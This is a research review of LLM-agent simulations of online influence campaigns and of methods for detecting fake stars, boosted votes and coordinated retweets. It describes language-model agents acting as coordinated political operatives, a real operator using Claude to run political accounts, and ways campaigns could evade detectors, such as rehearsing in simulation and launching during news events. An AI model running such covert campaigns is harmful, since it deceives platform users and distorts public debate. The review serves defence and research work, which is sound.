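Agents driven by a language model still follow a rule about when to share things, but the rule is implicit. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this rule for a small model, Mistral 7B. They showed it a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post too, repeating each question 200 times. The model shared at most 1 per cent of the time when two of ten contacts had shared, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A threshold based only on the fraction of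 contacts would give the same result in both cases.

Baumann and Starnini then replaced the model with random draws from the measured probabilities. In networks of 1,000 agents, this produced nearly the same cascades as querying the model each time, with far less computation. The substitution worked because the agents had no memory and did not read one another's comments. However, the probabilities describe how Mistral responds to a prompt to maximise engagement. Finding out whether three fake contacts would persuade a person still requires evidence about people.

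### Price, prompts and sameness

The GitHub simulation described earlier ran 3 million rule-based agents in about 20 minutes on one machine. The simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) had only 50 agents, but each step took about an hour, so a run of 50 steps took about two days. With better engineering, Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated three months of their 100 channels in about 29 hours on one graphics processor. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes saving money by using language models only for the most important users and simple rules for everyone else.

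High prices limit how often researchers can rerun a simulation to check whether its result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the layout of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the persona was written as a descriptive bullet list than when it was written as a paragraph of plain prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

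A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded the layout was harmless. Some other choices in the same study, including how the program presented the history of the game, had little effect, and nobody could have predicted which choices would matter.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a similar problem with forwarding. Small changes in wording moved the share of forwarded messages from 2 to 24 per cent, when the real share was about 10 per cent. They then set the rate from real data and used the model only to select which messages to forward. This is a sensible division, but the model no longer explains how often people forward things.

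Agents that run on one model also tend to resemble one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how often different channels published posts with nearly the same meaning. The typical score was about 40 times higher for simulated channels than for real ones, even though neither group contained a campaign. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus, unlike arguments on real platforms. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists toxic behaviour among the things such simulations struggle to reproduce. If agents are too polite and too similar, a simulation may give a badly wrong estimate of a divisive campaign's effect.

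Language models are also trained on text about past events. In a simulation of the 2020 US election, a model whose training data includes the result may reproduce it, and the agents would then appear to predict an outcome that the model had memorised. Changing the names in the prompt may not help if the situation is still recognisable. The safest test uses events that happened after the model's training.

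### Ten operatives and a hashtag

Orlando and colleagues studied whether language-model agents would coordinate a campaign without human direction. Ten of their 50 agents were operatives instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were organic users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed it. All 50 agents used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

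The operatives worked under three conditions, with three runs of each:

- With a common goal, each operative knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- With teammate awareness, each operative also had a list of the others.
- With joint planning, the operatives also reviewed their results every five steps and proposed strategies. A separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

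Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning. The last column below shows how much of the gain from joint planning the operatives achieved with teammate awareness alone:

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Joint planning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | More than all |
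| Density of links between operatives | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | All |
| Positive tone of comments between operatives | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Overlap in what operatives reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Organic reshares per operative's post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 61% |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 | 58% |

The conclusion fits the first two rows well, but those measures had little room to rise. Ten operatives can have only 90 links, counting each direction separately, and they already had about 67 with only a common goal. In the last four rows, which are closer to a campaign's aims, awareness produced about 40 to 60 per cent of the gain. Joint planning still seems to have helped noticeably, although three runs per condition are too few to measure the difference well.

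The operatives given only a common goal may also have been able to identify their teammates, because the hashtag was initially secret and anyone who used it early on was almost certainly one of them. This may be why 82 per cent of their reshares were of one another's posts before they had a list of names.

A more serious problem is that the prompt for teammate awareness may have told the operatives to coordinate. Orlando and colleagues say that the operatives coordinated without explicit guidelines, but their appendix describes this prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" along with the names. If it did, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them. A fourth condition with the names but no such instructions would make it possible to distinguish the two.

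The paper is also unclear about how much the agents decided for themselves. According to the main text, they chose their own actions, but according to the appendix, a random draw determined whether an action took place and the model wrote the content. The model presumably still chose which posts to reshare, so the findings about whom operatives supported are more informative than those about how active they were.

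More than 80 per cent of sympathetic organic agents adopted the hashtag after at most ten exposures, while opponents needed more. These results are probably weak evidence about real platforms, because a fifth of all accounts were operatives and each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per step, half of them from accounts it did not follow, so even opponents could hardly avoid the campaign. The diversity of organic users who engaged with the operatives stayed about the same when coordination improved.

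The operatives' plans resembled documented influence operations. For example, they planned to boost posts that had already done well. Llama's training data probably included descriptions of influence operations, which weakens this resemblance as evidence of spontaneous coordination. For a defender, though, the source of the strategy matters less than whether the agents can carry it out.

Ye and Emilio Ferrara worked on both this study and the later paper on robustness. According to the later paper, even an exploratory simulation should show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. The coordination study used several seeds but only one model, and does not report testing other wordings of the prompts. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge the single model and the small number of runs as limitations.

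### Measuring belief in IO Factory

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger campaigns and tried to measure their effect on opinions. The main experiments had 10,000 organic users, called civilians, and 1,000 operatives. A manager agent reviewed the campaign's progress and sent the operatives private guidance. The campaign moved through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading messages and adapting them. In a separate run, the software handled 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operatives.

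Olejnik and colleagues simulated two campaigns, one to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to reduce trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times and paired each run with a baseline run that had the same civilians and platform but no operatives or manager.

Civilians had a score from 0 to 10 for each opinion. When a civilian saw a post, a language model judged whether it was relevant, which side it supported and how persuasive it was. A fixed rule then changed the civilian's score by:

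persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness to change × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.4 and the judge's confidence is 0.8. If the update rate is 0.1 and the openness and repetition weights are 1, the score moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 in the direction the post supports. The repetition weight falls each time the civilian sees the post again, until it reaches a minimum.

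The main outcome was how much further opinions moved in the campaign's direction than they did in the baseline. The difference was 0.130 points for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three differences were statistically significant.

The direction of these effects is unsurprising, because the rule moves civilians towards whatever relevant posts support, and the operatives wrote posts that supported the campaign. The size of the effects depends heavily on the update rate, which the researchers set. Doubling that rate would roughly double the effects as long as few civilians reached either end of the scale. Olejnik and colleagues stress that these figures do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

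The exposure records are more informative than the final scores. About 90 per cent of the measured exposures in the institutions campaign changed a civilian's score, compared with 29 per cent for insects and 34 per cent for Russia. By the end, 43 per cent of civilians' measured posts in the institutions campaign were about public institutions, while in the other campaign 3 per cent were about trust in Russia and 1 per cent about eating insects. Much of the institutions campaign's larger effect may therefore have come from civilians discussing the subject among themselves. But the baseline runs did not measure how often civilians raised these topics, so it is unclear how much of that discussion the campaign caused. The baseline runs also did not replace the 1,000 operatives with ordinary users, so some of the difference may come simply from having more accounts.

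Olejnik and colleagues designed the software to let researchers change the follower network, the feed and the campaign's rules. The main results compare topics, and runs with and without operatives, but do not rank tactics or defences. One model, Gemma 4 31B, controlled the agents, wrote their posts and rated how persuasive the posts were. If Gemma overrates its own style of argument, the simulation will overstate the campaign's effect. Olejnik and colleagues recommend comparing Gemma's ratings with people's and repeating the experiments with other models.

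### Do the agents behave like people?

Most studies of language-model agents have offered little evidence on this question. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) examined 35 simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, an earlier version of their review of validation. Fifteen of the simulations relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers asked a language model to judge whether the agents were realistic.

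Larooij and Törnberg also criticise many of the comparisons with real data. A simulation meant to test a feed algorithm needs to show that its agents react to one another as users do, but it might show only that their posts read like real tweets. One simulation they reviewed did test such a reaction. Comments on a simulated Reddit were given an initial like or dislike, and the agents followed the crowd more than people do. If agents generally do this, simulations will exaggerate the effect of fake votes.

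Antonakaki and Ioannidis's study of Telegram is one of the more demanding tests. They built their agents from channels' posts between March and May 2025, then simulated June to August, which included the war between Iran and Israel. They used Qwen2.5, released in 2024, so its training data could not have included the war. They compared the agents with two simple models that reused channels' old posts. The static model kept each channel's usual rate of posting, while the reactive model posted more when official channels did.

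| Measure | Language-model agents | Reactive model | Static model | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily posts about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 1 |
| Increase on the first day of the war | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | None | 10.6 times |
| Share of posts about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| Cascades that reached four or more channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
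| Overlap with real forwarding links | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Classifier's ability to spot simulated posts (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.5 |

The language-model agents predicted timing better than the simple rule-based models did, but they were worse at predicting what channels would discuss and whom they would forward. Their cascades were too large, while those of the rule-based models were too small. Overall, the language-model agents did not clearly reproduce real cascades better than the rule-based models.

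Even the agents' advantage in timing may have a simple explanation. The simulation replayed real messages from 20 official and state-media channels throughout the test, so the agents received news of the war as it happened. The reactive model received only the number of messages those channels had posted, and because it reused old posts, it could not shift its posts toward the war. A rule that counted official messages about the conflict and raised the number of posts on that topic might have done as well. The study doesn't include such a rule or a replay baseline.

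Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can overcome the main problems, for example by giving models more context and training them further on social science data. They consider the simulations already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) offers some support for further training. Models fine-tuned on real posts came closest to human writing, although a classifier could still detect differences.

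Defenders can also point out that most of these tests used old or small models. Qwen2.5 was two years old when the Telegram study came out. Stronger models may well imitate people better, but this isn't guaranteed. People miss posts, misread them and lose interest, so a model that reads every post carefully may be less realistic. The best response to the critics would be a stronger model that beats good simple rules on several held-out campaigns and gives similar results when researchers reword its prompts.

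### A campaign that used Claude

Real campaigns have already used language models to control accounts. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts promoting political messages for paying clients. Claude wrote content and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, much as the agents in these simulations do. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Anthropic banned the operator but had not confirmed who was behind the messages.

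None of the content went viral, and the operator seemed to care more about sustained engagement than about large cascades. In a simulation that measured success by the spread of a hashtag, this campaign would probably count as a failure, even if it was giving the clients what they wanted. IO Factory fits the campaign better because it focuses on repeated exposure and gradual changes in opinion. But Anthropic's account does not show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, so it can't be used to check whether IO Factory's rule for changing opinions is realistic.

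Operatives also made up a far larger share of the accounts in the simulations, at 20 per cent in the coordination study and 9 per cent in IO Factory, whereas a hundred accounts are a tiny fraction of those on a major platform. The simulated operatives planned much of the campaign themselves, while the real operator chose the clients' messages and set up the accounts. The case confirms that language models can make the everyday decisions of a campaign, but it offers little evidence that they can run one without people.

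### Rehearsing an attack

A simulation used to test defences against influence campaigns can also help an organiser find a campaign that gets past them. The software is becoming easy to use. *OpenIIR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) presents an open platform with a simulated social network that can run on a laptop. The platform can also simulate producers of false claims and detection programs adapting to each other over many generations. Researchers could use the most successful producers to improve detectors, but propagandists could also use them to avoid detection.

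For now, defenders probably gain more than attackers from simulations of how users respond. An organiser can try several messages on a real platform and see which one works, so an inaccurate simulation is a poor substitute. Researchers usually can't run such tests ethically, and a simulation may be their only option. Rehearsing against detectors in simulation is more worrying, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and doesn't put the organiser's accounts at risk, as it would on a real platform.

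Researchers handle this risk differently. Orlando and colleagues published their code and an interactive dashboard, arguing that openness helps others prepare defences. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only invented stories and released their detectors, settings and results. They withheld the campaign texts and the prompts that produced them, but offer the campaign generator to researchers on request.

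Withholding prompts makes misuse slightly harder, though a capable organiser could write new ones. It also makes the research harder to check, which matters because the layout of a prompt can change a result by 76 percentage points. Giving independent researchers access to the full prompts on request, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis do with their generator, seems a reasonable compromise. Those researchers could reword the prompts, switch to another model and report how far the results change without publishing the campaign material.

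## Using simulations to detect manipulated amplification

An analyst studying a real platform has only an event log and must work out whether anyone organised the stars, votes and retweets in it. A simulation could help in several ways, but most of the evidence on real campaigns comes from detectors that don't use one.

### Purchased stars

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, used a program called StarScout to search GitHub's public event log, which recorded 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100 and promise to deliver them by a certain date. They therefore need either throwaway accounts or accounts that star many customers' projects at about the same time. StarScout looks for both patterns:

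- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and does nothing else on GitHub. StarScout ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 of them.
- **Lockstep.** At least 50 accounts star at least ten of the same repositories, with half or more of the group starring each repository within a 30-day period.

Many popular repositories have a few fake stars that they never asked for, probably because merchants' accounts star them to look normal. StarScout therefore keeps a repository only if suspected stars make up more than 10 per cent of its total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of its new stars. This filter reduced the results from six million suspected stars in 26,254 repositories to 3.81 million in 18,617. About 301,000 accounts gave the remaining stars.

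In a test by He and colleagues, StarScout detected 81 per cent of the 847 repositories and 76 per cent of the 15,672 accounts in a known malware operation. The researchers also found that about 90 per cent of all the repositories StarScout flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57 and 4 per cent. This is good evidence that most flagged repositories broke some rule, but weaker evidence that they bought stars, because GitHub also removes malware that nobody paid to promote.

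Innocent users can produce the same patterns. If a teacher recommends a dozen small projects and 60 students star them all in one week, their stars match the lockstep pattern and could pass the final filter. If the teacher gave marks for starring the projects, the stars would break GitHub's rule against rewarded activity, but the log would look the same. He and colleagues accept that StarScout's evidence alone does not justify punishing anyone, which would usually require private information such as IP addresses. Even if 99 per cent of the flagged repositories had bought stars, about 180 would be innocent.

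The study also estimated how real users respond to stars. A 1 per cent increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month, 0.03 per cent more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. A 1 per cent increase in real stars was associated with 0.36 per cent more real stars the next month. The Multiplexity-Based Model described earlier would treat the two kinds of star alike, so it would probably exaggerate the effect of buying stars. These estimates don't prove cause and effect, since careless owners may be more likely both to buy stars and to neglect their projects. Still, a modeller could use them instead of guessing how strongly agents react to stars.

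### Boosted votes

Reddit does not publish who voted for what, so outside researchers can't search for lockstep voting. Some have cast votes themselves. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) examines how raising a thread's score affects its visibility. Vice reported on another project in which researchers voted with fake accounts. They easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a forum about network security. They had less success in the busier r/worldnews, but could still push posts down, for example from 70 points to 30. They advised starting the down-votes as soon as possible after a post appears.

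Early votes matter because later voters can see them. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some comments an up-vote, some a down-vote and the rest nothing. The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, and those with the extra up-vote were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high rating. An extra down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people correcting it, so it had little effect overall.

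Random assignment was essential because good comments attract both early and late up-votes, as Taylor explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). Up-votes led to more up-votes for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for comments on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit and got different results for comments:

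| Effect on the average final score | 2013 experiment, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra up-vote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No clear gain |
| One extra down-vote | Little change | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The Reddit experiment covered 93,019 posts. An up-vote made a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The averages are noisy because a few posts score far higher than the rest, but a difference also appeared in tests that compared the full range of scores.

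According to Glenski and Weninger, the 2013 experiment took place on a site that ordered content by time, so an extra vote changed the score people saw but not the comment's position. On Reddit, a vote can also change how many people see a post. A simulation needs separate rules for these two effects, and the 2013 results are useful mainly for modeling how people respond to the score.

The experiments also show that removing fake votes does not undo their effect. If a post would have scored 100 points without interference, an early fake up-vote raises its score to about 111 on average, even after an investigator subtracts the fake vote. The extra points come from real users, so a detector that examines their accounts will find nothing suspicious. A simulation could help estimate how many of a post's real votes resulted from the fake one, if it accurately modeled how people respond to earlier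 votes.

### Coordinated retweets

Retweets are public, so analysts can look for accounts that repeatedly share the same tweets. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, developed a method that requires neither a simulation nor a list of known manipulators. For retweets, the analyst takes these steps:

1. List the tweets each account has retweeted, leaving out accounts with fewer than ten retweets.
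2. Give each tweet a weight, which is lower if many accounts retweeted it.
3. Use the weighted lists to score the similarity of each pair of accounts from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the strongest 0.5 per cent of links, and treat accounts that are still connected as a group.

The weights stop popular tweets from linking everyone. In a typical version, a tweet's weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that retweeted it. Among 10,000 accounts, a tweet with 5,000 retweeters has a weight of 0.69, and one with ten has a weight of 6.9. Suppose Ana and Ben each retweet one popular and one obscure tweet. Their similarity is 0.01 if they have only the popular tweet in common and 0.99 if they have only the obscure one in common.

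Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to 11,669 accounts that tweeted about the White Helmets between April 2018 and March 2019. They found one group that retweeted support for the organisation and another that retweeted attacks on it. The researchers then checked the flagged accounts by hand and judged most of them to be coordinated. This check was not fully independent, because they regarded any accounts that shared many retweets as suspicious in this context.

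Pacheco and colleagues also looked for shared images, account names, posting times and sequences of hashtags. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group with matching hashtags had 404 accounts. All of them used an app that tweeted at President Trump after fatal shootings. If their owners had knowingly signed up to protest, the accounts were coordinated but not necessarily deceptive. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method cannot determine intent. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

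There will always be a strongest 0.5 per cent of links, even if every account acted independently. To know whether those links are surprisingly strong, an analyst needs to estimate how similar users would be without coordination.

### Randomised timestamps

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, estimate this by randomising the times in the real log. If Ana and Ben retweet the same tweet 40 seconds apart, the program draws new times for both retweets 100 times and counts how often the gap is 40 seconds or less. If this happens *r* times, then:

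*p* = (*r* + 1) / (100 + 1)

The result depends on how the program draws the new times. If it draws them from the whole period when each account was active, there may be no gap as short as 40 seconds among the 100, which gives a *p* of 0.01. But if the tweet went viral and the program draws from the times at which anyone retweeted it, 30 of the 100 gaps might be that short. The *p* is then 0.31, and the timing no longer looks suspicious.

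Iannucci and colleagues combine these values across everything two accounts both shared, then look for groups with unusually low values. They also worked out when a group is too small or too weakly coordinated to find. For independent pairs of accounts, the average of −log *p* is 1. For coordinated pairs it is 1 + μ, where μ is the strength of the signal. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, reliable detection is impossible if μ is below about:

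√(2 × log(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Below this limit, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 34 per cent for any test. Among 10,000 accounts, the limit is 0.47 for a group of 50 and 1.24 for a group of ten. Finding no sign of a ten-account campaign is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Combining several kinds of action lowers the limit, and four independent kinds with equally strong signals halve it. The formulas assume that the pairs are independent, and they are most accurate for large populations, so the exact numbers are only a guide.

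The study tested the method on 26 labelled information operations and seven kinds of action, such as sharing links and replying to posts. Its results agreed with the labels better than previously published results, although the tests were not exactly the same. The researchers could nearly always find a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, even when that group was not the labelled operation. How they randomised the times also affected how detectable most kinds of coordination appeared.

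Comparison with organic users can overturn a claim of coordination. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) re-examined claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. According to Iannucci and colleagues' summary, the statistical evidence for this coordination disappeared once the comparison included organic accounts.

Randomising timestamps is a very simple form of simulation. It keeps the real record of who acted on what and changes only the times, so it requires few assumptions. But researchers can't use it to estimate how many people shared a story as a result of a fake account sharing it first.

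### A simulated norm

An agent-based model could provide a fuller picture of organic activity, including how people respond to one another. Suppose a repository gained 400 stars yesterday, and an analyst wants to know whether that is suspicious. The analyst would:

1. calibrate the agents on earlier activity that contains as little manipulation as possible;
2. run the model 1,000 times for yesterday, including any relevant news;
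3. count the runs in which a comparable repository gained at least 400 stars;
4. flag the real repository if there were very few such runs.

If three runs reached 400 stars, the same formula would give a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Even with a perfect model, about 40 out of 10,000 organic repositories would look at least this unusual on any given day. The analyst could conclude that yesterday's gain was unusual, but would still have to find out why.

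The existing models have significant flaws for this purpose. Ground-event agents, for example, never star a new repository, so any new project with a sudden rise in stars would look manipulated. Before using a model to detect manipulation, an analyst should check it on many ordinary repositories. About 1 per cent of them should fall in the most extreme 1 per cent of its simulated results. If 5 per cent do, the model will produce five times as many false alarms as its probabilities imply.

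### Planted campaigns

Researchers can also use simulation to test a detector. They add a simulated campaign to a real or simulated log, run the detector without labels showing which accounts belong to the campaign, and compare the accounts it flags with the true list. This measures the detector's accuracy but doesn't establish whether any real account belongs to a campaign.

In their study of Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns written by a language model in both real data and their simulation. In the real data, detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed when the campaign reworded its messages, left out links or spread its posts over time. A detector that compared the meaning of messages found loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones. Its false alarms also affected some political perspectives more than others,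 so a platform that acted on them would treat some sides unfairly.

Every detector failed in the simulation because the channels were already so alike that a campaign's similar messages did not stand out. A researcher who used only the simulation might have rejected the one detector that worked on loud campaigns in real data.

Synthetic data can make inauthentic users too easy to detect. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tested a detector on small synthetic datasets with 40 authentic and six inauthentic users. The authentic users took 1,000 actions in total at uniformly random times over a week, or about one every ten minutes across the whole group. The inauthentic users averaged between 1 and 1.5 actions a minute during their active periods. A detector could do well on this data by treating any burst as inauthentic.

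A detector tuned on evenly spread activity could fail badly on real platforms because it might flag ordinary quick forwarding as manipulation. Quick forwarding is common on Telegram. In the Telegram data, about a tenth of forwards came within roughly two minutes of the original post, and such a detector might flag many of them.

Planting campaigns in real data avoids most of these problems, but the real data may already contain manipulators that nobody has labelled. If a detector finds them, the test wrongly counts them as false alarms. Researchers should therefore inspect at least a sample of the false alarms by hand.

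### Competing explanations

Suppose an investigator wants to know what caused a suspicious cascade in which a post got 2,000 retweets in six hours. They could simulate three explanations: ordinary sharing alone, ordinary sharing after a television report, and ordinary sharing with 50 fake accounts. They would run each version 1,000 times and count how many simulated cascades resembled the real one in size, depth and speed. Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation.

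This method can compare only the explanations that someone has thought to simulate. Suppose 2 of the ordinary cascades, 60 of the television cascades and 40 of the campaign cascades are similar enough to the observed one. If the investigator considers only ordinary sharing and a campaign, the evidence favours a campaign by 20 to 1. If the investigator also considers the television report, the evidence favours the report over a campaign by 3 to 2.

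An investigator can also easily favour one explanation by accident. If they try twenty versions of the campaign, with different numbers of accounts and posting schedules, but only one version of organic sharing, the campaign explanation has twenty chances to fit. A fairer comparison would average the results over all plausible versions of each explanation.

Different sharing rules can produce similar cascades, so an investigator should use more than the shape of the retweet tree. The ages of the accounts and whether they had repeatedly acted together before could be more informative. If 45 of the first 50 accounts to share a post were a week old, a television report would be a poor explanation for the sharing. But the investigator may not need a simulation in that case, because counting the new accounts would be enough to justify a closer look.

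### Tests on real campaigns

No published study appears to show that an agent-based simulator improves the detection of real campaigns. The Telegram study comes closest, but it only used planted campaigns to measure existing detectors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also describe an earlier simulator called BotSim, unrelated to the BotSim discussed above. Its developers found that detectors trained on older datasets were less accurate on a simulated network of bots run by a language model. This suggests that the detectors may have a weakness, but it doesn't show that training on the simulated bots would help them find real ones.

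Detectors that don't use simulated agents have at least been tested on real influence operations. Iannucci and colleagues used 26 of them, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses data from such operations to compare three coordination detectors with a method based on changes in accounts' behaviour.

Researchers could test a simulator directly by training one version of a detector on real campaigns alone and another on the same campaigns plus simulated ones. They would set both to produce the same number of false alarms, then compare how many later campaigns each one found. The test data should include organic bursts from news events and fan communities, and a version with randomised timestamps would be a good additional baseline.

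Such a test would depend on the platform's list of known campaigns, which is incomplete. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that lists based on suspended accounts mostly contain the kinds of manipulation that platforms can already detect. A simulator that helped find a new kind might not score any higher on the test.

### News, fans and contaminated logs

In the Telegram data, posts about the conflict rose about tenfold on the first day of the war between Iran and Israel. A model of organic activity that did not include the war would have flagged almost the whole discussion as manipulated.

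Adding news to the model reduces these false alarms, but it also lets organisers make a campaign harder to detect from message totals alone by launching it during a major news event. Suppose organic activity on a quiet day averages 1,000 messages with a standard deviation of 200. A campaign that adds 500 messages raises the total by 2.5 standard deviations. On a major news day with an average of 10,000 messages and a standard deviation of 2,000, the same campaign raises the total by only 0.25 standard deviations.

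Fan activity can look even more like an influence campaign than reactions to news do. If a band's followers publicly agree to post the same hashtag when a single comes out, thousands of accounts will post similar messages within minutes. This isn't an influence campaign, because nobody is hiding the coordination. An analyst could correctly detect the coordination by comparing the posts with a simulation of independent users, but would need to read the fans' earlier posts to learn that they had planned it openly.

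A model trained on data that contain manipulation may learn to treat it as normal. In July 2024, 3,499 of the roughly 21,000 GitHub repositories that gained at least 50 stars, or almost 17 per cent, had suspected fake-star campaigns. An analyst who used that month as the norm and flagged only the largest 1 per cent of gains would flag about 210 repositories. Even if all of these were among the 3,499, the analyst would miss 94 per cent of the suspected campaigns.

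The SocialSim data had this problem too. In Twitter data from the programme, Pacheco and colleagues found their White Helmets groups and clusters that promoted cryptocurrencies in apparent pump-and-dump schemes. He and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified more than 63,000 GitHub accounts suspected of selling stars between 2015 and 2019, a period that includes the months Blythe and colleagues used to train their agents. If any of those accounts were among the 3 million users in the simulation, the agents based on them would have reproduced paid starring as if it were organic activity.

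Randomising timestamps can also hide manipulation. Suppose 90 of a tweet's 100 retweets came from fake accounts within the same minute. If the program draws new times from all the retweets of that tweet, most of the new times will also fall in that minute, and the fake accounts' timing will look normal. This method best protects viral tweets from false alarms, but it may miss campaigns that produce most of a tweet's activity.

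Analysts can remove known manipulators before training, but this does not fully clean the data. StarScout missed about a fifth of the repositories in the malware operation, and similar ones would remain. Removing fake accounts also leaves behind the real votes and stars they attracted. A partial solution is to train the model on several versions of the data, with strict, moderate and no filtering, and see whether it flags the same topics each time. If a topic looks suspicious only under strict filtering, the analyst should be less confident about it.

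### Sixteen campaigns and 200 false alarms

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if campaigns are rare. Imagine a platform with 10,000 topics, 20 of which involve manipulated amplification. A detector finds 80 per cent of the manipulated topics and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the organic ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated topics | 16 | 4 | 20 |
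| Organic topics | About 200 | About 9,780 | 9,980 |

Only 16 of about 216 alerts, or roughly 7 per cent, are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct while the detector still finds 16 campaigns, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Improving the detection rate would help much less. If the detector found all 20 campaigns but its false-alarm rate stayed at 2 per cent, about 9 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

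The same reasoning applies to the cascade with 2,000 retweets. If one cascade in 500 involves a campaign, evidence that is 20 times as likely under a campaign as under ordinary sharing raises the probability of a campaign to only about 4 per cent. The investigator would need a ratio of about 500 to 1 to make a campaign as likely as not. Other grounds for suspicion, such as a tip from a former employee of the organiser, would raise the starting probability, and the same simulation could then be much more persuasive.

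A second check can remove many false alarms. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 13 manipulated topics and four organic ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because a viral news story might trigger false alarms in both detectors. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the first simulates how fast a story spreads, the second could use the dates when the accounts joined the platform.

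StarScout's final filter is a real example of a useful second check. Only 14 per cent of all the repositories flagged for low-activity accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 79 per cent of those that passed the filter. Disappearance is an imperfect sign of manipulation, but such a large difference suggests that the filter removed many innocent repositories.

A platform could reasonably use even the first list of 216 topics to decide what its investigators should examine. If each topic took an hour to check, they would spend about 14 hours per campaign found. Publishing the topics as manipulated would be indefensible, because about 200 of the accusations would be false.
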